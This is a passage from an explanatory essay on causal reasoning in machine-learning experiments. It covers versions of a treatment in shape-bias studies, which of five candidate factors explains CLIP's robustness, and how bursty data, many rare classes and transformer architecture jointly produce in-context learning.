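Statisticians commonly make a related assumption, that a treatment has only one version or at least that its versions have the same effects. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013) discuss it in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* illustrates it with a study of cycling and weight loss. Everyone in the cycling group rides 30 miles a week, but some ride on hills and others on flat ground. If riding on hills burns more energy, each person has three possible outcomes (for hills, flat ground and no cycling) rather than the two the researchers assumed.

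Tian and Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency rely on this assumption, because their definitions use a single outcome for each training run with the factor and a single outcome without it. If "increased shape reliance" is the treatment, repainting and edge maps are two versions of it. In the ResNet18 networks of the first comparison, robustness rose by 13.0 points with repainting and fell by 2.7 with edge maps. The effect of increased shape reliance on robustness therefore has no single value until someone specifies how to increase it.

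There are several ways to train on repainted images, and their results differ. Geirhos and colleagues found that mean corruption error, compared with ordinary training, was 0.6 higher after training on repainted images alone, 7.4 lower after training on repainted and ordinary images together, and 2.9 lower when more training on ordinary images followed the combined training. The condition without the factor also usually has several versions in retraining, depending on what replaces the factor. In medicine, the untreated condition may have only one, as *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* says of patients who never receive a liver transplant.

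VanderWeele and Hernán describe situations in which ignoring differences between versions does not lead to wrong conclusions, and ways to compare versions. An engineer who plans to copy the joint training exactly needs only its total effect. Claims about total effects are also easier to defend. The title of *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) attributes both robustness and shape-based vision to one change in training, without claiming that either produced the other.

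### Did the networks prefer texture in the first place?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute that networks have the texture bias that repainting was meant to change. They argue that the cue-conflict test favours texture for networks because style transfer carries over contours and colours along with texture, and spreads the texture across the background as well as the object. They also argue that the test favours shape for people, because participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects.

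Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, converted images to greyscale, or cut them into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts the shapes of its parts. The percentages show accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

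| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks rely mainly on local shape, not on texture, but the comparison is uneven. In their check of their methods, smoothing with almost the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling. Shuffling also introduces artificial edges between the squares. The contrast between people and networks is more reliable because both classified the same altered images.

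Another problem with the cue-conflict score is that it ignores overall accuracy. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network which recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one which recognizes 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which classes the networks can choose from. When Kim, Lee and colleagues allowed ImageNet-trained networks all their usual classes, the networks recognized the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so shape made up about 16% of the correct answers. When they restricted the classes, the networks recognized the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%, and shape's share rose to 40%.

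The choice between counts and ratios also matters for Mummadi and colleagues' result. By count, their edge-map network relied more on shape than the network trained on repainted photographs, with 46 shape choices against 34. By Geirhos and colleagues' ratio, its shape bias was lower, at 75% against 94%, because it also made more texture choices. Their main objection holds on either measure, because edge maps greatly increased shape reliance over ordinary training without improving robustness.

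Geirhos and colleagues' retraining result also still holds for the shape-bias score, which rose from 22% to 81% because of the repainting. What changed inside the network is less certain. Burgert and colleagues' main comparison of 12 networks includes none trained on repainted images, so it cannot show whether repainting made a network less dependent on local shape.

Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that a network can make more shape-based choices without learning many new features. They used repainted images to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift an ordinary network's internal signals. The network then made 130 shape-based choices out of 400, up from 63. They concluded that ordinary training had already produced features for shape but gave them little weight.

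These features may not represent the shape of the whole object. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of images, such as a wolf and an elephant, by arranging the same 16 squares in two ways. A network has to name both images correctly, which it cannot do from the squares alone. Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Shape bias can rise because a network relies less on texture or more on the contours of parts, even if it gets no better at combining the parts. If that is what repainting did, we would learn little about the benefits of recognizing whole shapes even from a perfect experiment on the link between shape bias and robustness.

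## Which difference made CLIP robust: separating five candidate causes

OpenAI's image model CLIP, released in 2021, lost much less accuracy than earlier networks when the test images came from a new source. It differed from those networks in several ways, so the comparison did not show which difference made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five candidate causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

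### How CLIP differs from earlier classifiers

An ordinary image classifier trains on photographs that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes, as in ImageNet. CLIP trains on images and the text that accompanied them on the web. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text. Training minimizes a *contrastive loss*, which is low when the lists for an image and its own text are more alike than the lists for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, called a *prompt*, such as "a photo of a candle", and chooses the class whose prompt matches best.

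ImageNetV2 is a newer set of test photographs, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on both sets. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses only about 6. CLIP also did unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (objects against random backgrounds and from odd angles). Years of robustness research had produced no training technique that helped on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

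OpenAI had already found that the architecture and size of the network did not explain this. Fang and colleagues listed five remaining differences:

- training set size, with 400 million images, about 300 times as many as in ImageNet
- training distribution, meaning which kinds of image the training set contains and in what proportions
- language supervision in training, with free text in place of class labels
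- language prompts at test time
- the contrastive loss

### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

A network that recognizes more ordinary photographs usually recognizes more sketches too. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a *confounder* in comparisons of robustness, because it differs between networks and goes along with their scores on the shifted test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed it with a measure called *effective robustness*:

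$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained network whose ordinary accuracy is $x$. To find $\beta$, researchers plot the ordinary and shifted accuracies of many such networks, rescaling each accuracy to $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ so that the points lie close to a straight line, and then fit a line. If ImageNet networks with 60% ordinary accuracy typically get 20% of sketches right, a network with the same ordinary accuracy that gets 35% of sketches right has an effective robustness of 15 points.

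### The same photographs with captions or labels

To test language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both class labels and their original text. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team used the old web addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags. Their dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's photographs, and for 94% of them the text includes the name of the class. The team then trained some networks on the text with CLIP's method and others on the labels.

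| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on captions | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Trained on all the labels | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Label training at the captions network's ImageNet accuracy (interpolated) | 31.5% | 25.3% | 11.9% | 4.1% | 6.9% |

The network trained on captions was much less accurate on every test, so judging whether captions harm robustness requires comparing it with a classifier of similar ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues also trained classifiers on parts of the data, and two of these had ImageNet accuracies of 29.3% and 33.8%. Interpolating between them gives the last row. Compared with that row, the captions network did slightly worse on three tests and better on ObjectNet, with an average difference of −0.4 points.

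Half a million captions may be too few to teach a network much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to as much as 38.3%, but the average difference, estimated by the same interpolation, was about zero.

They describe the loss as the only difference between the two kinds of network, but the number of passes over the data also differed (32 for captions, 90 for labels), as did the batch sizes and learning rules. These differences probably matter little, because *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites tests of several hundred networks in which changes to the training algorithm seldom affected effective robustness.

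Fang and colleagues also ran the converse experiment, turning captions into plain labels. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They started with a network trained on the images alone using SimCLR, a contrastive method that treats two altered copies of the same image as a matching pair. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, and finished training the network on these, with the matched names as labels.

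This network got 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP training on the same images and their captions gave 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two networks had similar effective robustness. Training on full captions was not necessary for robustness in this set-up, although the first network's labels still came from the captions.

### Size, prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size mainly by citing earlier experiments. Networks trained on a random part of a dataset had lower accuracy than networks trained on all of it, but about the same effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had found that the main exceptions to the ImageNet trend were networks with much more training data, but some networks with more data gained no effective robustness. Both findings make sense if extra data helps only when it is of a different kind. However, the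 experiments with random parts of a dataset are only indirect evidence about growing a dataset to 400 million images, because they made datasets smaller.

Testing prompts required no retraining, because prompts only affect how people use the finished network. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred variants, changing the class names or the number of sentences, or surrounding the class name with random words. Some variants gave higher effective robustness, but only because they made the network much less accurate.

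Random guessing can also raise effective robustness. If the classifier trained on all the labels in ImageNet-Captions guesses on half the images, its accuracy roughly halves, to 24.4% on ImageNet and 5.4% on sketches. But classifiers that reach 24.4% on ImageNet because they trained on fewer photographs get only about 2.5% of sketches right. Guessing therefore adds almost 3 points of effective robustness, even though it makes the classifier less accurate on both test sets. The less accurate prompts did no better than this kind of guessing.

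For the contrastive loss, they examined networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and similar image-only methods. These had little or no effective robustness.

They concluded that the training distribution was almost entirely responsible. Arguing by elimination is risky, because the list may omit a cause or a test may be too weak to detect one. But they also had positive evidence, since networks trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than networks trained on ImageNet, whether they learned from captions or labels.

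### Did language supervision cause the robustness?

Fang and colleagues add that language supervision has an "indirect" effect on robustness. It makes training on hundreds of millions of varied images practical, because captions already exist on the web, whereas sorting the images into consistent classes would be very laborious. The variety of the images then makes the network robust. In causal terms, the training images mediate the effect of language supervision on robustness.

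Whether language supervision caused the robustness then depends on which effect one means. Let $R(1,d)$ be the effective robustness of networks trained with language supervision on a set of images $d$, and $R(0,d)$ that of networks trained without it on the same images. The *direct effect* is the difference that language makes when the images stay the same:

$$R(1,d) - R(0,d).$$

The *total effect* lets the images change as well. If $d_1$ is the set that researchers collect when they can use captions, and $d_0$ the set they would otherwise have used, it is

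$$R(1,d_1) - R(0,d_0) = \big[R(1,d_1) - R(0,d_1)\big] + \big[R(0,d_1) - R(0,d_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the direct effect of language supervision when training on the varied images, and the YFCC experiment suggests it is close to zero. The second is the benefit of having the varied images, which is positive if $d_0$ is something like ImageNet. So language supervision largely caused CLIP's robustness if we count its total effect, but hardly caused it if we count only the direct effect.

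Someone choosing whether to train on captions or labels for a fixed collection of images needs to know the direct effect, while a laboratory deciding how to gather a new dataset needs to know the total effect. But the total effect depends on what researchers would have done without captions, which retraining cannot show. They might have stayed with ImageNet, or they might have trained an image-only method on photographs from the web, in which case language made less difference.

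### Combinations that the tests left out

The ImageNet-Captions experiment measured the direct effect of language when training on ImageNet's photographs, $R(1,d_0) - R(0,d_0)$. This equals the direct effect when training on varied images only if language and images do not *interact*, meaning that the effect of one does not depend on the other. They could easily interact, because a caption may help by describing details that a class label leaves out, and a varied collection may contain more such details.

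The YFCC experiment used varied images, but its network without captions was first trained with a contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues also trained a classifier from scratch on the YFCC labels, but its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison, so they could not rule out that varied images produce robustness only when combined with a contrastive loss. Testing the five factors one at a time covers only a few of their 32 possible combinations.

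*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) found that the effect of the loss on robustness depends on the dataset. It compared CLIP training with ordinary classification, taking the class labels from the captions. On two collections of web images, LAION-15M and CC-12M, the classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style networks. On YFCC they were always less robust. With 2.2 million YFCC images, for example, CLIP training gave 16.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 10.8% on shifted tests, while classification gave 15.1% and 8.4%. CLIP's higher ImageNet accuracy explains some of the gap on the shifted tests, but probably not all of it. An experiment on any one of these datasets would have given a misleading answer about the loss in general.

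A later experiment also found an advantage for CLIP training. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP-style networks and classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs and drawings. Both became more robust as the number of styles increased, but the CLIP-style networks remained more robust than the classifiers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason, and a mathematical analysis in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) also finds a benefit from rich captions. However, the drawings in Kempf and colleagues' experiment had only template captions such as "a sketch of a dog", so any richness came from the photographs' captions. Language may have a modest direct effect that Fang and colleagues' experiments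 missed.

Those experiments also used much less data than CLIP, whose training set was about 860 times the size of ImageNet-Captions and 27 times the size of YFCC-15M. Feuer and colleagues warn that trends among inaccurate networks may not hold for accurate ones when the loss is different. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outside researchers have to study similar models trained on public data.

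### Which images matter

Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution. Their experiments show that YFCC's images are better for robustness than ImageNet's, but the two collections differ in many ways, and the researchers did not vary diversity separately.

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP-style networks on six sources of captioned images. No source was best on every test. Stock photos from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. They then mixed 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, and effective robustness was between the levels for the two sources alone. It was still between them when they used all 30 million images. If variety of sources were the cause, the mixture should have done at least as well as the better source.

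CLIP may also be robust because its web training data contain images much like the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) took about 200 million images, mostly from LAION, and removed the 8.3 million that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. CLIP trained on the remaining images had 44.8% accuracy on sketches, compared with 50.2% when trained on the full set. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary images would get only about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

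But removing images that resemble particular test sketches leaves many other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 11 million renditions (drawings, paintings and similar images) remained after images resembling those in any of six tests were removed. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a network to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to build a training set of 57 million photographs. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP-style networks on tests from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind.

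| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The last row is a control for the loss of ambiguous images, such as collages. The photographs-only set excluded many of these too, which might have caused the fall in accuracy, but adding clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy without the ambiguous images. The photographs-only networks did about 40% as well on most rendition tests as networks trained on random LAION samples of the same size, and this ratio was nearly constant from 4 million to 57 million training images.

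CLIP's robustness therefore seems to have at least two explanations. On sketches and paintings, much of it comes from training on such images. On shifted tests made of photographs, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the networks trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness as those trained on all kinds of LAION images. Some other feature of web photographs must explain this robustness, but these experiments do not identify it.

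Training on other styles can also improve accuracy on a style that is missing from training. Kempf and colleagues tested networks on sketches of certain classes and varied the styles in the training set while keeping its size comparable. Networks trained almost entirely on photographs reached 19.5% accuracy. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3%, so the other styles alone provided about 43% of the total gain. This is the best evidence that diversity itself matters, although some styles helped much more than others and a few slightly lowered accuracy.

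### A different choice of ordinary test

All these claims about effective robustness use ImageNet as the ordinary test, which matches the training data of the ImageNet networks. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) built another ordinary test from YFCC images. When they used it instead of ImageNet to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2, the ranking reversed, and the ImageNet networks appeared more robust than the YFCC networks. A network tends to look robust when the ordinary test does not match its training data, because its low accuracy on that test lowers the accuracy predicted for it on the shifted test.

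Shi and colleagues recommend predicting shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each training set. This lowered the average effective robustness of LAION-trained networks from 5.96 points to zero, and that of YFCC-trained networks from 2.59 to 0.77. The result held fairly well for LAION-trained models not used to fit the prediction, whose average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3.

Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models are not more robust than standard classifiers, which goes too far as an answer to the causal question. A LAION test probably includes drawings, since LAION does, and training on drawings raises accuracy on it. Using that accuracy to predict accuracy on sketches therefore removes part of the training images' effect from the comparison. Shi and colleagues do show that the amount of robustness to be explained depends on which accuracy is held fixed.

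The same choice affects claims about newer training methods. *AspectCLIP* (2026) reports that changing CLIP's objective to allow for the many ways of describing one image raises accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Any method that improves ordinary accuracy should also raise accuracy on these tests, so this result alone doesn't show that the new objective makes a network more robust in Taori and colleagues' sense.

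## Data statistics that produce in-context learning: causes that work only together

If a prompt ends with "blick = red, dax = green, blick =", a language model will usually continue with "red", even though the code was not in its training data and its weights do not change while it processes the prompt. Using examples in the prompt this way is called *in-context learning*. *In-weights learning* instead stores information in the weights gradually during training, as when a model learns the capital of Greece.

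Nobody designed language models to learn in context, but researchers noticed that GPT-3 could. At the time, transformers were replacing *recurrent* networks, which read a text one item at a time and carry a running summary forward, so the new architecture was an obvious candidate for the cause. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested both the architecture and the statistics of the training data, and found that neither was enough on its own.

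### Sequences of handwritten characters

Natural text is *bursty*, meaning that words occur in clusters. "Athens" is absent from most documents and occurs many times in a few. Text also contains a huge number of rare words. To vary these statistics, Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. They showed a network eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth drawing, the *query*, whose label it had to predict.

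Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels. In a bursty sequence, it could also find the query's character among the eight drawings and copy its label. A second character appeared just as often, so that the network couldn't succeed by giving the most common label without looking at the query. Each of the two test sequences allows only one strategy, either memorizing or copying.

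| Sequence | The eight labelled drawings | What gives the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Training, bursty | The query's character three times, another character three times, two others | Memory or context |
| Training, non-bursty | Eight characters at random | Memory, almost always |
| Test of in-context learning | Two new characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random | Context only (chance 50%) |
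| Test of in-weights learning | Eight trained characters, none of them the query's | Memory only (chance usually 1 in 1,600) |

Chan and colleagues trained small transformers for 500,000 steps, with three or five seeds per condition. The larger the share of bursty sequences, the better the networks learned in context and the worse they did on the memory test. They then fixed the bursty share at 90% and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. This also improved in-context learning and weakened memorization. Networks trained on 1,600 characters memorized more slowly even after the same number of encounters per character, so the weaker memorization was not due only to seeing each character less often in a larger set.

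Two further changes had the same effect. One gave each character several possible labels, much as a word can have several meanings, but kept its label the same within a sequence. The other increased the variation among drawings of a character. The second result surprised Chan and colleagues because more variation makes characters harder to recognize under either strategy. However, it hindered memorization more.

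Large language models can do both kinds of learning, but these networks mostly did one or the other. They did both only when a few characters in the training data were very common and most were rare. In a *Zipfian* distribution, the frequency of the character with rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the networks memorized the ten most common characters and still learned new ones in context. When $\alpha$ was much larger, they lost in-context learning. Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training regime, so the match with language could be a coincidence.

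### Neither the data nor the architecture

To compare architectures, Chan and colleagues kept the data at 1,600 characters and 90% bursty sequences, and replaced the transformer with a plain recurrent network or an LSTM, a recurrent design with a better memory. They tried 15 learning rate schedules for each design at each of two depths, and none of the 60 runs learned in context above chance. If we treat the runs as one sample, the success rate for such settings is probably below about 5%. The transformers also memorized at least as well, so the recurrent networks had not simply used their capacity for memorizing instead of in-context learning.

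The transformers and LSTMs were only roughly matched in size. The 12-layer transformer had 831,479 weights and the 12-layer LSTM had 627,959, although the two-layer versions were closer, at 331,639 and 297,719. The size difference seems unlikely to explain why one architecture succeeded and the other failed completely.

Let $B$ stand for bursty data, $C$ for many rare classes (here, characters) and $T$ for a transformer. In Mackie's form, the result is

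$$P \iff (B \text{ and } C \text{ and } T \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y,$$

where $P$ is in-context learning and $X$ covers everything else the successful runs shared, such as a workable learning rate. Each of the three factors is an INUS condition, a needed part of a combination that is enough for the result but is not the only such combination. A transformer trained without burstiness or with few classes did not learn in context, and neither did a recurrent network trained with both. Together with the successful runs, these three arms are enough to show that each factor was needed alongside the other two. $Y$ is not empty, because researchers had already taught other networks to learn in context by reshuffling the labels in every sequence, which makes memorizing them useless.

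In-context learning therefore depends on both the data and the architecture, though naming just one as the cause can be a reasonable answer to a narrower question. Among transformers, differences in the data explain why some learn in context and others do not, which is useful to someone who wants the ability in a transformer trained on something other than language. The data statistics cannot explain why GPT-3 learned in context when earlier recurrent language models had not, because the text used to train those models was bursty too. The change in architecture can explain it, along with GPT-3's much larger scale.

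The claim about architecture should also specify what transformers were compared with, which in Chan and colleagues' experiments was two recurrent designs. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that multi-layer perceptrons, a much older and simpler design, learn in context about as well as transformers for the same amount of computation. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) finds that Mamba, a newer design that carries a running summary forward as recurrent networks do, is a capable in-context learner, though designs of its type struggle with retrieval. Both papers used other tasks and training data, so they do not contradict the recurrent networks' failure on Omniglot, but they do rule out the general claim that in-context learning requires a transformer.

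### Longer training removes the ability

Chan and colleagues stopped training at 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps on entirely bursty sequences with 1,600 characters. In-context learning peaked after the point where the earlier runs had ended, then faded while memorization slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the decline in in-context learning.

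Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade somewhat when part of the data was non-bursty. That is less surprising, because the network cannot solve non-bursty sequences by copying from the context and eventually has to memorize. In the longer runs, every sequence could be solved from the context, and in-context learning still faded.

The combination of bursty data, many classes and a transformer was sufficient for in-context learning at 500,000 training steps, but not at 50 million. Increasing the number of classes made the decline in in-context learning more gradual. A Zipfian distribution with $\alpha = 1$ delayed the peak, but $\alpha = 2$ prevented in-context learning altogether. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as the experiment ran.

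These results isolate the effect of the number of classes better than the original experiment did. Singh and colleagues compared 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each against 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each, so both sets contained 256,000 labelled drawings. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with the set that had more characters.

Networks that learn in context do not always lose the ability completely. In the experiments of *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), it weakened after a few million steps but never quite disappeared. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) varied the number of different training tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them immediately. Those trained on a moderate number learned in context first and lost the ability later, and those trained on many often kept it to the end of training.

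In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that in-context learning lasts when the context contains an exact copy of the query. In the earlier experiments, the context's drawings of the query character usually differed from the query itself. With identical drawings, in-context learning persisted in a two-layer network, and a 12-layer network showed no sign of losing it. The researchers had predicted this from a simple mathematical model in which the strategy that forms faster is also the one the network uses in the long run, provided it solves the task equally well. Looking for an imperfect match in the context is slightly less reliable than using memory, and an exact match removes that disadvantage.

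### Necessary within this much training

A fixed stopping point also affects claims of necessity. Suppose a property appears after $t_1$ steps with a factor and after $t_0$ steps without it. An experiment that stops after $N$ steps will find the factor necessary whenever

$$t_1 \le N < t_0.$$

If the property would never appear without the factor, $t_0$ is infinite and the finding holds for any longer run. If the factor only makes learning four times faster, the finding holds for training budgets between $t_1$ and $4t_1$, but training for longer than $4t_1$ would overturn it.

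In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers a list of paired symbols and then the first symbol of one pair, and the network had to supply the second. The networks learned the task even when the relevant pair appeared only once in the list, but repeating it there made the ability appear up to about four times sooner. Showing certain symbols more often across the whole training set made it appear up to about twice as soon. Too much repetition was harmful, because a network could then succeed by giving the most frequent second symbol in the list, which fails on lists without repetition.

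The two experiments removed different things, so this result does not quite refute Chan and colleagues' claim that burstiness is necessary. Zucchet and colleagues' lists without repetition always contained the answer once. In Chan and colleagues' non-bursty sequences, each of the eight drawings had a 1 in 1,600 chance of showing the query's character, so the context contained the answer only about 0.5% of the time. Burstiness in the Omniglot experiment therefore combined two factors, having a relevant example in the context at all and having it more than once. Having a relevant example makes the context useful for prediction, and it is hard to see how in-context learning could arise without that. Repeating the example appears mainly to make in-context learning arise sooner.

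The waiting time can also depend heavily on the task. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, it grew with the number of pairs in the list to the power of 2.25, so doubling the list made the wait nearly five times as long. An experimenter who trained for the same length of time on the longer list could easily conclude that learning was impossible when it was only slow.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculated when a lack of rare words delays in-context learning and when it prevents it. In their simplified model, a share $f_r$ of queries concern rare words that cannot be memorized. The other queries concern common words, each with a usual partner, but a share $f_v$ of these have some other partner in the current text. Memory alone answers a share $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ of all queries. Once a network has memorized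 the usual partners, its loss on those queries is close to zero, and they no longer push its weights towards in-context learning. Only the remaining queries do, so the push shrinks to a fraction

$$1-(1-f_r)(1-f_v) = f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If both shares are 10%, the fraction is 0.19. In-context learning then gets about a fifth of the push, which delays it but need not prevent it. If both shares are zero, the fraction is zero too, and a network that has memorized everything has nothing left to gain from the context. Musat and colleagues also prove that burstiness multiplies the push, so that doubling the number of relevant examples doubles it, as long as they remain a small part of the context. The proofs cover a two-layer transformer under idealized conditions, including a very large vocabulary, so the exact fractions should not be expected in a real language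 model.

A delay in in-context learning can also become permanent if another strategy forms first. Singh and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences that in-context learning could not solve, but that the networks could solve by combining memory with the labels in the context. They then switched the networks to bursty sequences, which both strategies can solve. Networks switched early learned in context for a while, but networks switched late never did. A factor that only speeds up in-context learning may therefore determine whether it appears at all, if it has to form before a rival strategy is complete.

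*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) confirms that burstiness improves in-context learning, but reports that it slows in-weights learning only at first. By the end, networks trained on data with different levels of burstiness had memorized equally well. An experiment that stopped early would have found a trade-off between the two kinds of learning that disappears with more training.

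### From Omniglot to large language models

Chan and colleagues write that the statistics they studied "may explain" in-context learning in large language models. Philosophers of science distinguish a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes something that could have produced an outcome, from a *how-actually* explanation, which describes what did produce it. An oil stove found in a burnt-out house could have started the fire, but faulty wiring may have started it instead. The Omniglot experiment shows that burstiness and many rare classes can lead a transformer to learn in context. Natural text has both properties, but that doesn't establish that they are why GPT-3 learns in context.

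The how-possibly result still shows that in-context learning does not require an objective designed for it, enormous scale, or language. But text contains other things that might produce the ability, such as lists, worked exercises and side-by-side translations, and the Omniglot sequences had no counterpart to most of these. Chan and colleagues' networks were also trained to predict one label per sequence, while a language model predicts every next word, and BLOOM has about 200,000 times as many weights as their 12-layer transformer.

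To test whether the claim holds for language models, researchers would have to change these statistics in ordinary text, train models on it with the usual objective, and measure in-context learning. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, come closest. They measured induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They selected passages from a web corpus, varying how many contained a repeated pair of words but keeping passage length the same. Induction heads were stronger when more passages contained a repeated pair, and none formed when only 30% did.

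They then generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of the same corpus and trained 60 models on it, varying two quantities separately. *Frequency* is how often a word that has already occurred in the passage comes up again, and *reliability* is how often the same word follows it as before. The boundary they fitted between success and failure is at about 37% reliability when frequency is 10%, and about 89% when frequency is 1%. Total repetition alone does not determine whether the heads form. They formed with 10% frequency and 90% reliability but not with 90% frequency and 10% reliability, although 9% of words complete a repeated pair in both cases.

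In a third experiment, with fully synthetic text, no single property was sufficient for the heads to form. Some repetition was necessary, and by the main measure so was a dependence of each word on the one before it. A Zipfian distribution was not needed when there was plenty of repetition and did not help when there was very little. It made a difference only close to the boundary between these cases, where the heads formed if the distribution was Zipfian and the words also fell into categories. This is what we would expect of an INUS condition, and it supports the idea that Chan and colleagues' factors work together in language models too.

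The evidence has two gaps. Aoyama and colleagues trained each model on 1 billion tokens, so heads that did not form might have formed with more training. This gap is probably minor, because their formula for natural text predicts that heads form after about 46 million tokens when a model reads 16 passages of 1,024 tokens at a time. The larger gap is that they measured induction heads, not the ability to learn a new task from examples. Work by Yin and Steinhardt, which they cite, attributes this ability mainly to other components.

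Learning from examples may also depend on statistics other than repetition. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studies real language tasks, where examples in the context vary in their similarity to the question. It finds that the examples must also differ from one another in relevance, or the model may copy their labels indiscriminately. Chan and colleagues built a simple form of this contrast into their bursty sequences by repeating a second character.

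A more direct test could replace each name in a passage with one other name, such as "Athens" with "Oslo", in one arm of the experiment, and replace each occurrence of a name with a different name in the other arm. Both arms would lose the original facts, and researchers could keep overall name frequencies equal, but only the second arm would lose the clusters. Its passages would also be less coherent, so the control is not perfect. Researchers would need to train models of several sizes for several lengths of time, because the gap between the arms might shrink with size or training. If models in the second arm learned new tasks from examples just as well, then they would not need clusters of names in ordinary text, even though a transformer needed bursty sequences in the Omniglot experiment.

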